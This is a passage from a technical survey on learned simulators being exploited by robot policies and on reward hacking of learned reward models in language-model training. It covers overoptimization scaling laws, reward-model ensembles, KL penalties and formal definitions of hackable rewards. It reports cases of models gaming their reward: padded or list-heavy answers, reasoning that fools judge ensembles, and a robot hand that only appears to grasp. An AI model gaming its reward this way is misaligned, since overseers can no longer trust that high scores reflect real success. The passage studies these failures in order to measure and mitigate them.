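| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

Nearly all the false successes disappeared, while false failures rose from two to four, which could easily be chance. False successes are more harmful here because the policy would learn to imitate them, whereas the program discards false failures. But the second model was trained on more data as well as different data, and the clips used recorded actions, not actions from a policy trained to succeed in that model.

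### Repairing a model without new trials

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting a model with human judgments instead of real trials. A person who couldn't demonstrate a task may still notice that an object has passed through a wall. People would therefore compare two simulated transitions and choose the more physically plausible one.

If the model assigns probabilities $p_x$ and $p_y$ to transitions $x$ and $y$, training treats the chance that a person prefers $x$ as

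$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{p_x}{p_x + p_y}.$$

Suppose the model gives a 90 percent chance that an agent walks through a wall and a 10 percent chance that it stops. The formula then predicts that a person will choose stopping only 10 percent of the time. When the person chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to walking through. The person has to be asked which transition is more realistic, because someone asked which is better for the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

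*RENEW* directs more of its questions to starting states where an ensemble of three networks disagrees. In the maze experiments, Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained each network on 500 transitions, then used 1,600 preference labels over three rounds, recomputing the disagreement each round. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | 1,600 labels, starting states chosen uniformly | 1,600 labels, *RENEW* |
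|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing questions by disagreement helped most in the two smaller mazes. The advantage is less certain in the larger ones, where the confidence intervals overlap. These experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not the real return of a policy trained in it, and a single remaining gap in a wall may be enough for a policy to find a false shortcut.

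The labels also came from an error-free program with access to the true dynamics, not from people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million preference labels to learn dynamics from scratch as well as training on 1,000 real transitions did. The method is therefore more promising for repairing an existing model whose errors are obvious to people. It would be less useful for a jam caused by a few millimeters of misalignment, which a person might not notice.

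### The cost of learning from failures

Every other method in this section corrects an optimistic error by having the agent act on it. In a video game, the agent loses one run. On a robot, someone usually has to watch the trial, stop unsafe movements and reset the scene, and Ibarz and colleagues warn that repeated collisions eventually wear out any experimental setup. Some failures are too dangerous to reproduce for training data. For example, Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, although this looks more like an ordinary modeling failure than a policy exploiting its simulator.

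Retraining can also introduce new errors, because changing a network's weights to correct one prediction changes others. In the block-pushing game Sokoban, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that 100,000 labels on uniformly chosen starting states left the model less accurate than before, while the same number chosen by disagreement improved it. Mixing in old data, as Guo and colleagues do, reduces this kind of forgetting. The next policy may still find errors to exploit, so the retrained model has to be tested against the real environment too.

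Correction usually ends when the policy is deployed, even though the robot and its surroundings keep changing. Ibarz and colleagues report that wear on a gripper's fingers reduced one grasping policy's performance by 5 percent within 800 grasps, and that a walking policy can stop working after a few weeks. *WoVR* suggests using data from deployed robots to keep refining the simulator. The failures used to correct the model would then happen while people were relying on the robot.

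## The parallel with reward hacking against learned reward models

A robot's failed attempt shows what its simulator should have predicted. Language-model training has a similar problem with learned reward models, but the correct score for a response is harder to get. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred responses higher scores. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well. In the terms used so far, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

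*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that RLHF first estimates its objective from data and then optimizes it. Training a policy in a learned simulator does the same with the return. Reward models and learned simulators both learn from limited data and can look accurate on held-out examples, and then an optimizer searches for inputs with high predicted reward or return. With a reward model, the result can be *reward hacking*, in which a repetitive or overly long response scores well but people dislike it.

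A dynamics model can be wrong about what will happen, while a reward model can be wrong about how good people would find it. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had the right goal, survival, but its model was wrong about the fireballs. When a chatbot pads its answers to get a higher score from a reward model, the only error is in the score, since the answer itself has not been mispredicted.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

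Measuring reward hacking takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth, much as other researchers treat a physics simulator as reality. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10 percent of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called *proxies*, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

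They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning with PPO and *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far optimization had moved the policy from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which trust regions and behavioral priors also use. It is about 4 if the new policy typically makes its responses 55 times as likely as the starting policy did, since $\log 55 \approx 4$. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

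The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - bd), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward so that the starting policy's average score is 0 and the scores have a variance of 1.

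The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, at a height of $a^2/(4b)$, and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, which are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values.

| Responses compared ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
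| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Halving $b$ would double the height of the peak and move it to $d = 4$. In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so larger proxies could withstand more optimization.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same change in score, so KL divergence can't be used to compare it with best-of-n.

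One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, although the experiment treats its scores as correct.

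The optimizer's curse explains part of the shortfall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. But under that formula, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. The earlier example with unfamiliar actions had a similar decline.

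This pattern can occur without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold reward.

Whether every decline counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the term only if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below that of the starting policy. In the table, that would happen only beyond $d = 4$, although the gold reward starts to fall at $d = 2$.

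### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

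$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew which of these was best would gain only the expected maximum of about $2pM$ random draws, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

This suggests letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to $\log M$. Doubling the number of comparisons would then add only about 0.7 to the permitted divergence, which is enough to double $n$ in best-of-n sampling.

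Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three sizes of proxy and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$, but they barely distinguish the two logarithmic curves for this proxy. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted this proxy's results slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

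The theory also leaves out a real reward model's ability to generalize from one response to similar ones. In the theory, a response that appears in no comparison can only be expected to be average.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last resembles the penalties that offline methods use for uncertain predictions.

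Suppose four of five reward models give a padded answer a score of 2 and the fifth wrongly gives it 7, while all five give a better answer 2.5. The padded answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5. The better answer has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2, and it also scores higher on the mean minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies that mostly had 44 million. In some experiments they mislabeled 25 percent of the pairs, because human raters often disagree. With up to 12,500 responses to choose from, the gold reward never declined when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. With mislabeled pairs, it declined when they used the mean. Under PPO, these two methods reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

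Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But on two of the tasks, pairs of reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

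The pretraining seed made a clear difference. Eisenstein and colleagues chose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n sampling and used a larger reward model to compare them with the starting policy's summaries.

| Reward model used to choose the summary | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

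Similarly, in Singh's test of a robot simulator, ensemble members with a shared trunk underestimated their errors more than fully separate members did. In both cases, greater independence helped but did not solve the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant with reinforcement learning against the more diverse kind of ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8 percent in the human data to roughly 50 percent. On the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long. Training for factual accuracy on another dataset made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

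Reward models also have a problem that dynamics models don't, because comparisons determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. One reward model might score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another does and still rank the responses identically. The lowest or median score across models would then depend on arbitrary offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty in training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

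Later work also finds that using an ensemble does not remove errors that its members share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on the judgments of other models instead of known correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward from an ensemble of judges kept rising while accuracy fell. The language model had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

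*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this by distinguishing errors that all members of an ensemble share from errors specific to individual members. The same distinction explains the limits of ensembles of dynamics models. The paper also cites Gleave and Irving, who found that using ensemble disagreement to choose which responses to label worked no better than choosing at random. In robot and maze simulators, disagreement has been more useful for identifying where new data are needed.

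Ensembles of reward models also take a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because their members share one large network, and each adds only a small output layer or a small set of extra weights. In one comparison it cites, the extra weights worked better against reward hacking than the output layers did. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members built on the same pretrained network will share many errors.

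### Penalties and new data

Language-model training often uses the same kind of KL penalty as Dreamer 4. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that weight noticeably reduced performance. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss of performance. The two remedies probably work well together because a KL penalty applies to every change in behavior, while an ensemble can identify some of the risky ones.

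New comparisons can correct a reward model, just as new trials can correct a simulator. Suppose people label fresh responses $k$ times during training, and the reward model learns from them each time. Gao and colleagues estimate that the final gold reward would be

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $bd\log k$, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to 16. This extrapolation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round.

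Short rollouts have no direct counterpart in these experiments, because a reward model scores each finished response only once.

### From exploitable models to hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. The definition of an exploitable model has the same form, with two transition models in place of two reward functions. The paper also proves that if the policy set is rich enough, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

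Their proof relies on returns being linear in the reward. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the *visit count*, which is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Doubling every reward therefore doubles every return.

A policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it remains in a certain state, and it stays there with probability $q$ at each step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $1/(1 - 0.9q)$. Raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.7 to the return, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 4.7. Negating every reward also gives another valid reward function, which ranks all policies in reverse, but transition probabilities can't be negated because they must lie between 0 and 1.

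The gradient argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies whether the returns differ because of the rewards or because of the transitions, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

The paper also shows how to turn any exploitable pair of transition models into a hackable pair of reward functions. Let $\pi$ be better than $\pi'$ in reality and worse in the model, and let $F^{\pi}$ and $F^{\pi'}$ be their visit counts in the real environment. The new reward for each state and action is

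$$R' = F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}.$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at a loading dock and nothing on a ramp. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted steps add up to 10. In reality, $\pi$ spends 8 of them at the dock and 2 on the ramp, while $\pi'$ spends 3 at the dock and 7 on the ramp. The model wrongly predicts that $\pi'$ spends more time at the dock. The new reward is then −5 at the dock and +5 on the ramp. Under this reward, $\pi$ earns −30 and $\pi'$ earns 20, which reverses their ranking under the original reward.

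The construction uses the faulty model only to select the two policies, and the new reward doesn't reproduce the model's predictions. Changing the sign of the original reward would also reverse the ranking, with returns of −8 and −3. The result therefore doesn't show that the two failures are equally common or equally serious.

The reverse construction can fail. Suppose the true reward is 1 for action A and 0 for action B in every state, and a proxy reward swaps these values. One policy always chooses A and the other always chooses B. The two rewards are hackable because they rank these policies in opposite orders. But no error about transitions could reverse the ranking under the true reward, because the policy that chooses A earns 1 at every step whatever state it reaches, and the other always earns 0.

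The example works only if the choice is limited to policies that ignore the state. If a policy could choose A in some states and B in others, its return would depend on which states it visits, so errors in the transition model could make its ranking wrong.

Reward models and transition models also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a set always allows a proxy reward that differs meaningfully from the true reward but is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With just two policies, they always do. Every reward function then ranks the two in the same order as the true reward, in the opposite order or as equal, so no such proxy exists. The paper found no comparable guarantee for transition models.

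### Checking predictions and checking judgments

A person can test a simulator's prediction by carrying out the action. If the model predicts that a square piece will slide onto a stick and the piece jams, the next camera image shows the error, even if no one expected the jam.

A reward model's error may have no such correction, because the model is trained on human judgments, which can be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the people giving feedback can't tell the difference, more labels from them will only reinforce the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture this problem, because the gold model is correct by definition and can label any response.

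The difference is one of degree. A touch sensor could show whether the hand was really holding the ball. Math problems have correct answers, which made it possible to measure accuracy falling on GSM8K while the reward rose. It is much harder to check whether an essay is insightful. A learned simulator's false prediction can also go uncorrected if testing it would be too dangerous, or if the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset.

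The choice of judge also affects how much reward hacking researchers find. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models they were optimizing against. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons. Testing a policy with a judge trained on the same data is a little like testing it in the simulator where it trained.

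### When the simulator and the judge are both learned

Some robot systems have both problems. Xiao and colleagues, for example, use a vision-language model to judge their generated videos by estimating the probability that the task is complete.

In their system, a probability above 0.5 also ends the rollout. If the judge wrongly classifies a cup as standing securely on a shelf, the policy gets its reward and the video stops before the cup falls. The policy therefore gets no training signal to avoid the fall.

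Their training method also uses the judge's probability of success as the reward, rather than a simple verdict of success or failure. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts from the same starting point, so the policy can learn even when every attempt fails. But if the judge gives one failed attempt 0.3 and the others 0.1, training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempt more likely, even if the robot only looked closer to success.

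A low success rate on the real robot doesn't show whether the simulator or the judge was at fault. Researchers can test the simulator by replaying the same actions on the robot and comparing the real footage with the generated video. They can then test the judge by having it score the real footage and comparing its scores with what actually happened. The first test needs only a camera, but the second also needs a reliable way to tell whether the task succeeded.
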